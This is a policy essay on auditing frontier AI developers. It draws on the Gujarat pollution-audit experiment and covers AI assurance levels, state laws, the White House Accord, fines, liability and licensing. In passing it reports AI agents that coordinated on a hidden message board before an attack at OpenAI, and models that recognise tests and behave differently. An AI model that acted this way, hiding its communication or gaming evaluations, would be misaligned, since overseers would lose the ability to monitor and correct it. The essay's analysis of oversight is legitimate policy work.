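Most outside testing of frontier models has had little or no more force than private advice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers and evaluators work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are seldom public. The developer can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

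A duty to comply or explain might have helped at OpenAI in June 2026, when the staff on call learned of the agents' message board and let the test continue. If an outside evaluator had reported the board under such a duty, someone at OpenAI would have had to explain in writing why the test should continue. If the rule had required a senior leader to sign that explanation, the company's leaders would also have learned of the board two weeks before the attack. A condition that applied only at release would have helped less, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that led the attack.

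The more binding an auditor's finding is, the more a developer gains by influencing the auditor. Making a model's release depend on an auditor that the developer chooses and pays could therefore corrupt the audit without making the model safer. Textile mills in India provide unusually direct evidence about this problem.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the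 regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

Regulators, auditors and plants privately agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

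- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to accept it.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to do the work and earn a little.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

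Late in the second year, the researchers also secretly re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. This let them compare the auditors' reports with measurements other technicians took at the same places at nearly the same time.

Under the old rules, false reporting was routine. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a band just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the re-checked readings. An auditor inventing a number would choose one in that band because it would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, the auditors' reports overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points.

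The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from bringing in more honest people. Some false reporting continued, though. Under the new rules, 39 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the re-checked readings.

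A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of readings). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, which dropped by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, describes a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants, which makes the effect sound broader than it was.

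The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because a plant slightly above the limit faced little risk of punishment even if its pollution was reported honestly. The regulator warned plants that it would close them, or ordered their electricity cut off, in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 50 per cent over.

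The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reporting. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the fall. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were genuine, since the same plants had long records of violations. They introduced the four changes together, so they could not determine how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised.

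Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the evaluation. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed price. The High Court had already ordered the regulator in 2010 to act on the audits, after manufacturers complained that it did nothing with them, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

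### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the part of Gujarat's experience that most clearly applies to AI. Gujarat's original scheme had qualified auditors, limits on how long they could serve a client and the threat of being struck off, but it still failed while plants chose and paid their auditors. Similar safeguards for AI auditors may fail for the same reason. The experiment did not test whether audited companies could fund audits without corrupting them, because the plants did not pay into the central pool. But a developer that could neither choose its auditor nor negotiate the fee would have much less influence than Gujarat's plants had under the old rules.

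Honest reports change conduct mainly where somebody punishes the violations they reveal. The worst polluters cleaned up because the regulator was willing to cut off their electricity. Truthful audits of AI developers would probably achieve much less if no official acted on them.

The methods used to measure pollution don't transfer well to AI. Two technicians can sample the same waste pipe and compare their results with the same legal limit, but AI has no agreed unit of danger and few numerical limits. Two honest teams may disagree about a model because one is better at drawing out its abilities, so a different result on a re-check would not prove that the first team had lied. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

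Spot checks would also need a different design. An auditor in Gujarat with ten plants made 30 visits a year. If each visit had an independent one-in-five chance of being re-checked, the auditor had about a 0.1 per cent chance of avoiding every re-check (0.8^30). An AI auditor with two clients would have a 64 per cent chance (0.8^2). Officials would do better to re-check part of every AI audit, for example by having a second team repeat a few randomly chosen tests.

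Random assignment is also harder when there are only a few developers, because an auditor may need months to learn how one company works. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in complicated industries and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. For example, an official body could assign each developer an auditor for three years and then replace that auditor. The developer still would not choose its auditor, and the auditor would have time to use what it had learned.

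### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed proposal for what an AI auditor should examine. It has more than 40 contributors and comes from a group led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, which promotes such audits. Several contributors work for bodies that test AI or could sell audits, so they have an interest in the field's growth, though the paper openly acknowledges that current audits can establish little.

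Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might test the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that customers use and accurately report that its safeguards work, while the company runs a more dangerous prototype internally. A company can also change a model's tools or filters after the audit, or protect its public service but leave the model's weights exposed.

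The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a finding deserves. Audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but only audits at the upper two are meant to catch a company that deliberately deceives its auditor.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system through an API, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, and practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
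| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, records of past incidents, and interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, and any process or decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

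Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are loose. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought that level 1 was already achievable and that level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, given some investment. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time, but hoped level 3 could be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027.

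A level 1 audit would almost certainly have missed the trouble at OpenAI, because the auditor would have tested one product from outside. A level 2 auditor who asked for recent security alerts could have found the alarm of 27 June, but might have accepted the staff's explanation. A level 3 auditor would have monitored the company continuously and had the right to follow up anything worrying. Price is a weak argument against deeper audits for the largest developers. A company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years could buy a $1 million audit every year for about 0.03 per cent of that spending. Developers probably worry more about sharing secrets with outsiders and taking engineers away from other work to answer their questions.

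Developers could give auditors deep access without handing over copies. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, use monitored devices, or divide the work so that few people see the most sensitive material. The developer should not see the auditor's test questions, since it could train a model to pass them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor assume the worst, as financial auditors can when a client withholds records.

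They also want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and the finding to lapse when one of them changes materially. This suits products that change monthly far better than a yearly certificate does. But someone has to decide which changes are material, and a developer that updates its model every week would want few changes to count.

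### Illinois and California

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. The rest of the Act resembles the laws of California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

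The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company, so the audit can examine internal use as well as products on sale.

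Only the attorney general can act on a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum first penalty is about the price of one level 2 audit. The report may matter more than the fine. It gives the attorney general evidence that an outsider would struggle to collect, and it gives the public a reason to ask what happened next.

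SB 315 shares the main fault of Gujarat's original scheme, which is that the audited company hires the auditor. A ban on financial interests does not stop the auditor from wanting next year's contract. Auditors in Gujarat compared plants with legal pollution limits, whereas an auditor in Illinois measures the company against a plan that the company wrote, so a company with a weak plan may still get a clean report. However, an auditor of OpenAI or Google would get far more public attention than an auditor of a dye works, and might fear for its reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in markets with few auditors, but recent American history made them doubt that it is enough without a regulator.

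Law firms, including Cooley in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), have described SB 315 as a move from disclosure to verification. They are right about the direction, but no audit is due until 2028. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress may take up again in 2027, could displace the audit requirement before anyone has carried out an audit.

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), provides for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models. The law sets requirements for the verifiers' expertise and methods, and the state's Government Operations Agency will oversee the scheme from 1 January 2027. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. A developer may ask for an assessment if it thinks customers, insurers or government buyers will value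 one.

The companion bill AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, required AI auditors to enrol with the same agency and allowed the public to report auditors' misconduct. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes California's new laws as creating a process for validating AI auditors. Such a process can remove incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it does not require developers to fix the problems auditors find.

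Illinois will require developers to have an auditor, whereas California will only decide who is qualified to be one. A developer could satisfy Illinois with a verifier that meets California's requirements, and Illinois could insist on this or set its own test of competence. Neither state has stopped companies from choosing their own auditors, which was the change that did most to make auditors independent of their clients in Gujarat.

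### Promises made by the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Among other steps, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

Embedded evaluators could see problems that a yearly audit would miss. Someone already in OpenAI's building might have heard about the message board in June, before the attack. But evaluators who share an office with engineers for a year may come to adopt their assumptions. The promise also covers access but not what happens after a bad finding. Unless their contract gives evaluators a right to publish or to go to a regulator, only the company can act on the finding, and it can also end the arrangement.

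Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator independently makes the same check. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

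The Accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the White House announced several dates after officials met the companies, as CNA (2026) reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
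| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. This gap may be harmless, since an auditor could use the month to learn about the company and criticise its draft standards. But each company chooses its own auditor and sets its own standard, and the Accord gives no official the power to reject either.

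The board committee is the Accord's most useful part because, of the people who receive the findings, only directors can order managers to delay a model or change how they test it. How freely directors use that authority will vary between companies. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace directors who displease him.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could create problems under competition law, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute that set the standards would largely remove this risk, since the companies would be following a law instead of an agreement among themselves. The Accord says only that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law over time.

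| Scheme | Must the developer take part? | Who receives the findings | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The developer, the attorney general, the emergency management agency and, in redacted form, the public | The attorney general, by seeking a penalty |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer that requests the assessment | The developer |
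| Embedded evaluators | No | The company, and others if the contract allows it | The company |
| White House Accord | No | The board committee | The board and the managers who answer to it |

None of these schemes requires a developer to get a good finding before release. Some bills propose government review before release, which would create that requirement. Courts can also impose an outside assessor on a single company as part of a settlement, with penalties if the company ignores the terms.

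### Objections to relying on auditors

The most immediate difficulty is a shortage of qualified people. A good auditor needs to understand model testing, computer security and corporate governance, and sometimes biology or chemistry too. Brundage and colleagues argue that no single organisation needs all of these skills, because a lead auditor can hire specialists for parts of the work and take responsibility for the whole. Someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task without leading the audit. For security testing, auditors can draw on an established industry.

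Using private auditors does more to broaden the range of expertise available than to increase the number of experts. Auditors will recruit from the same small group of people as the AI Office and the UK institute, and can probably pay them more. A government that relies on auditors may therefore find it harder to hire the people it needs to check the auditors' work. Illinois's delay until 2028 would otherwise look too long, but giving the field time to train more people is a fair reason for it.

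Auditors also depend on their clients for money. Rules in other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than about 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each one below 15 per cent, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. It could take on other work, but advising the same developers would create a new conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit, and call for research into other ways of paying auditors.

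A levy would be a better solution than a higher limit. Each developer would pay a fixed sum to a public body, which would assign and pay the auditor. Gujarat's present scheme also combines assigned auditors with a fixed price. The objection is that a developer could be assigned an incompetent auditor it could not dismiss. The public body could hear complaints and replace the auditor, and it could publish its reasons so that a developer could not quietly get rid of a strict one.

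Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. An evaluator that needs an invitation, as Wijk and colleagues did, has to consider whether it will be invited again. A legal right of access would remove that worry, which funding from a levy or a charity cannot do.

Some risks involve classified information that an auditor without a security clearance cannot see. Judging whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon, for instance, may require comparing its answers with such information. Brundage and colleagues expect clearances and government involvement only at level 4. At lower levels, a government laboratory could run the classified tests and tell the auditor whether the model passed, while the auditor examined everything else. The events at OpenAI suggest that this would leave the auditor a great deal to examine, since finding the message board took access to the company's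 logs and a willingness to read them, but no classified information.

Dividing the work this way means the auditor signs a conclusion that rests partly on evidence it has not seen. The auditor should say so in its report and name the government body that supplied the result. Export controls may also stop an American developer from showing foreign auditors certain technical information.

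## Fines, liability and the developer's reasons to comply

An audit report changes what a developer does only if ignoring it would hurt the developer. Most frontier AI laws rely on fines for this, so their effectiveness depends heavily on whether the fines are large enough to deter developers.

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard answer in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that an offender compares what a breach would bring with what it would probably cost. A company that weighs only money will therefore comply when

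p × F > G

To make a breach unprofitable on average, the fine multiplied by the chance that the company ends up paying it must exceed the gain from the breach. If skipping a test would save a developer $10 million and the chance of paying is one in five, the fine must exceed $50 million.

A developer is less likely to pay a fine than to be caught, because officials must also prove the breach and defend the fine in court. Suppose officials detect half of all breaches, can prove 60 per cent of those, and 80 per cent of the resulting fines survive appeal. The developer then pays for 24 per cent of its breaches, so the fine must be more than four times the gain from a breach to make breaching unprofitable on average.

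Becker noticed that governments can save money by inspecting less and raising fines. If a government halves the chance that a company has to pay and doubles the fine, the expected fine, p × F, stays the same. Enacting a larger fine costs almost nothing, while inspectors need salaries. This stops working when the fine exceeds what the company can pay or what the law allows.

### The fines beside a developer's revenue

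California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois both set limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A bipartisan draft in Congress would also set the penalty at $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The European Commission can impose much larger fines, of 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

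Two American bills would impose daily fines. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model. It sets a maximum fine of $2 million for each day of a violation and $20 million for each day that a developer defies an emergency order. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). S. 2938, a Senate bill, instead sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which would prevent a judge from imposing a token fine.

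Anthropic is the easiest developer to compare with these figures, because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. Its latest stated run rate, for the end of October 2026, was about $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. That is $222 million a day. A run rate is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company has not yet earned that much in a year. Anthropic's reported revenue for July to September was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), or $184 million a day.

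| Maximum fine | Amount for Anthropic | Time to earn it at the run rate | Time to earn it at reported revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| AI Act, on 2025 turnover | About $130 million | 14 hours | 17 hours |
| AI Act, on 2026 turnover | About $1.5 billion | 7 days | 8 days |
| Kill Switch Act, each day of a violation | $2 million | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
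| Kill Switch Act, each day of defying an order | $20 million | 2.2 hours | 2.6 hours |

The AI Act has two rows because it bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, which in EU competition cases means the last full year before the decision. Anthropic's growth rate and revenue per employee imply that it took in roughly $4.3 billion in 2025. If its fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, it will take in about $50 billion this year. The Commission could therefore fine the company more than ten times as much in January 2027 as in December 2026 for the same conduct, so the date of the decision can affect the fine more than the gravity of the breach does.

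OpenAI is private and publishes less. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts its revenue at about $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. At that rate, OpenAI would take in enough revenue to cover a $1 million fine in under 11 minutes. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so the gap between their revenues is only approximate.

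### From revenue to the gain from a breach

Comparing fines with revenue doesn't test Becker's condition, which depends on how much a developer gains by breaking a rule. A developer would earn most of its revenue whether or not it broke a rule, and it spends much of that revenue on computing. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so a $1.5 billion fine would be a heavier burden than "eight days of revenue" suggests.

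The relevant gain from a breach is the extra profit it brings. Suppose Anthropic skipped the twenty business days of evaluation that the EU's Code of Practice recommends and released a new model four weeks early. If the model raised revenue by 5 per cent and the company kept 40 cents of each extra dollar after costs, the gain would be $184 million in daily revenue × 0.05 × 0.40 × 28 days, or about $103 million.

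Neither a $1 million fine nor a fine of $2 million a day for 28 days ($56 million in total) would deter that breach, even if the company were certain to pay. The maximum fine under the AI Act, 3 per cent of turnover, would deter it if the chance of paying exceeded 79 per cent based on 2025 turnover, or 7 per cent based on 2026 turnover. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the 2026 threshold would rise to 69 per cent.

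The $20 million daily fine for defying an order works better than you would expect from its size. Over 28 days it would reach $560 million, which is enough to deter a developer that has an 18 per cent chance of having to pay. The real chance should be far higher, because officials know that they gave the order and the bill requires them to check that the developer carried it out.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation can deter minor violations, such as failing to file a report. A developer that would save $100,000 by not filing has a financial reason to file if the chance of a $1 million fine is above 10 per cent. But the fines give a company little financial reason to hold back a valuable model, because even if a prosecutor counted ten violations in one episode, the total would be at most $10 million.

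A fine can also discourage companies from reporting their own breaches. If a developer has a one in five chance of paying $50 million for a hidden breach, hiding it costs $10 million on average. A developer that weighs only money will report the breach if it expects to pay less than that, a discount of more than 80 per cent. The Kill Switch bill would direct officials to consider voluntary disclosure when they set a penalty, along with culpability, past violations and efforts to comply, but it does not specify a discount.

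### Why more inspections may change little

If legislators won't raise fines, regulators can try to catch more breaches. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-year test of this at 960 industrial plants, run by the same economists as the Gujarat audit experiment and with the same regulator. The regulator roughly doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen half of the plants, and it had to assign most of the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and average emissions hardly changed.

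The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. Most plants were within the limits or moderately over them, and the regulator seldom punished moderate violations severely, as the audit experiment also showed. The extra inspections produced more citations but few additional closures. In Becker's terms, they raised the chance that an official would see a violation but did little to raise the chance that the plant would be punished for it.

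When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to pollute most. About half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the most suspect might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues modelled these choices and estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would have helped it choose.

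An AI regulator has only a handful of developers to watch, so it mainly has to choose where to look inside each company. Demanding the logs of one test that has already gone wrong could achieve more than sending twenty routine questionnaires. Random checks are still useful for estimating how often problems occur, since a regulator that looks only where it is suspicious can't tell how much it is missing. But they are a weak deterrent unless officials are also willing to punish the ordinary breaches they find.

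### What the formula leaves out

Developers have other reasons to comply, and for the largest developers these probably outweigh any current fine. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $1 trillion in its share offering. If news of a serious breach lowered that by 1 per cent, its investors would lose about $10 billion, nearly seven times the largest fine the AI Act would allow on its 2026 turnover. Worried customers, such as banks, could also quickly cut their use of its models, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that most of the company's revenue depends on how much customers use them. About 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over the previous year.

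This pressure works best on faults that customers notice. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, predicted that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will win customers from those who can't. He may be right about businesses that fear an agent deleting their files. A customer has much less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

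A disaster would also damage the reputation of developers that did not cause it. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would harm its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This risk gives careful companies a reason to want rules for everyone, but a careless company has less reason to want them because it bears only part of the damage it causes.

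Staff have unusual power because they are scarce and, in California, employers cannot enforce noncompete agreements. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days. But they used that power to restore a chief executive, and staff may not always use it to slow a release.

A company's legal form can also affect its reasons to comply. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares, says that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty protects directors who choose to delay a model but doesn't require them to delay one. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how directors strike the balance.

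### Rivals who gain from a delay

Competition discourages compliance. Suppose two developers each decide whether to run a month of safety tests. The table shows the first developer's profit in millions of dollars, and it applies to the second with the roles reversed.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 100 | 40 |
| Developer skips the tests | 140 | 70 |

A developer earns $40 million more by skipping the tests if its rival tests, and $30 million more if its rival skips them too. Both therefore skip and earn $70 million each, although each would have earned $100 million if both had tested. An expected fine of just over $40 million for skipping makes testing more profitable for both. Neither then pays the fine, and each earns $30 million more than without the rule. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a company can sincerely favour a binding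 rule while refusing to follow it alone.

Anthropic seems to be in roughly this position. It has dropped its pledge to pause even if its rivals did not, and it warned investors that other companies might not adopt similar safety measures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concluded from the filing that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also understood Anthropic to be claiming in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

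Competitive pressure may affect start-ups more than large technology companies. A start-up that spends more than it earns has to keep attracting investors, and falling six months behind its competitors can put it out of business sooner than a lawsuit would. A fine due in three years does little to deter a company that expects by then to be either bankrupt or large enough to pay it easily.

### Liability and insurance

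Liability avoids one of the main weaknesses of fixed fines. People harmed by a developer can sue it for compensation, so the payment rises with the damage and isn't capped in advance. SB 53 gives victims no right to sue for a violation, though it lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. Victims can still sue for negligence, but they have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. They also can't sue for damages until the harm has happened. The message board at OpenAI injured nobody in June, so nobody could sue for damages over it.

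Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and a precaution would remove the risk. The expected damage is $500 million, so society should be willing to spend up to that amount on the precaution. A company with $20 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $200 million and it has no financial reason to spend more.

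Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argued that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive a $20 billion claim, which is about the most that insurers could plausibly cover for one company. Many start-ups plausibly could not, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's survival would depend on whether investors put in more money.

Trout's figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic had annual sales of about $2 billion. According to thezvi, it now has $131 billion on hand and could easily pay such a claim. OpenAI, however, may use up $45 billion in cash this year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), so it might still depend on investors' goodwill after a disaster. A much larger catastrophe could bankrupt either company.

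Trout concluded, to his own surprise and against his earlier work, that developers' inability to pay damages is not the main problem. He thinks competition, overconfidence and rivals' ability to copy safety research without paying for it distort developers' decisions more. His evidence includes a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. That supports the claim of underinvestment in safety research but doesn't establish its cause. He also guesses that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would not act very differently if his company had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

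Compulsory insurance could strengthen liability. If the company in the example bought another $20 billion of cover, victims could collect up to $40 billion, and the expected payout would rise to $400 million. If the insurer based its premium on the risk, the developer's incentive to take care would reflect that larger sum. The insurer could also inspect the company, require particular safeguards, or refuse to cover a reckless developer. But if the premium stayed the same whatever the developer did, the extra cover would not increase its incentive to take care. For accidents small enough for the policy to pay in full, the cover would remove that incentive, a problem economists call *moral hazard*.

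Insurers have a mixed record as private regulators. Some have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or helped customers avoid liability through superficial compliance. Current policies are also poorly matched to the most serious risks from frontier AI. Trout reports that they probably cover most of the small accidents seen so far, but almost all exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

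His remedy is an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and only a few large developers. Ideally, they would jointly own one specialised insurer, and the law would forbid a developer to insure itself through its own subsidiary. Companies that had to pay for one another's disasters would have a reason to watch one another, and a single insurer would have no competitor to undercut it. But the insurer could also become too lenient with the developers that own it, so an outside body would have to set its minimum standards.

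Pricing would be difficult too, since nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover one, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Trout has an interest in the idea because he works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research. His case against relying on ordinary, broad insurance goes against that interest and is the more persuasive part of the article.

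### A licence that only compliant developers want

Fines and lawsuits both depend on somebody finding the breach. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, examine rules that instead make a developer act on what it already knows about its model. A simple version works like this:

1. The regulator requires a model to refuse more than 80 per cent of dangerous requests.
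2. It charges $8 million to enter the market.
3. It offers a licence that lets the developer earn $10 million if the model refuses a dangerous request drawn at random, and nothing if the model answers it.
4. The developer, which knows its model's refusal rate, decides whether the licence is worth the fee.

A developer whose model refuses 70 per cent of such requests expects to earn $7 million, which is less than the fee, so it stays out. One whose model refuses 90 per cent expects $9 million and enters. The break-even refusal rate is 80 per cent, because 80 per cent of $10 million equals the $8 million fee. The regulator can therefore separate the two companies without knowing either refusal rate in advance. A real scheme would use many requests and offer several licences.

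Singh and colleagues proved that such a scheme can work perfectly only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. Common safety metrics do not meet this condition. Suppose a model must refuse at least 70 per cent of requests for help with hacking and at least 70 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. Model A refuses 95 per cent of the first kind and 50 per cent of the second, and Model B does the reverse, so both fail. But if the developer tosses a coin to decide which model answers each request, the service refuses 72.5 per cent of both kinds and passes, although neither model is any safer.

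The regulator could close this loophole by failing every result that a mixture could produce. But it would then also fail an honest developer whose single model refuses 72.5 per cent of both kinds of request, since the results look identical from outside. It could instead test the average across all requests, which a mixture cannot game in this way. That test would not necessarily protect the public, because it would pass model A by itself, and model A helps with half of the requests about biological weapons.

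The full mechanism is a long way from use on frontier models. Singh and colleagues tested it on fairness and on models that rely on misleading patterns in data. It assumes that companies respond rationally to expected profit and that a model behaves the same way in the test as in use, but a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them. The regulator would also have to keep unlicensed companies out and limit what licensed ones earn, and no government is likely to let a test score decide whether Anthropic may earn anything that year. Regulators can use the mathematical condition sooner, by checking whether a developer could combine two failing models into one that passes before they adopt a checklist.

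### Do compliance costs protect large companies?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that heavy compliance costs favour the dominant companies. Arithmetic partly supports this argument. If compliance costs $10 million a year whatever a company's size, a developer with sales of $500 million spends 2 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while one with sales of $50 billion spends 0.02 per cent.

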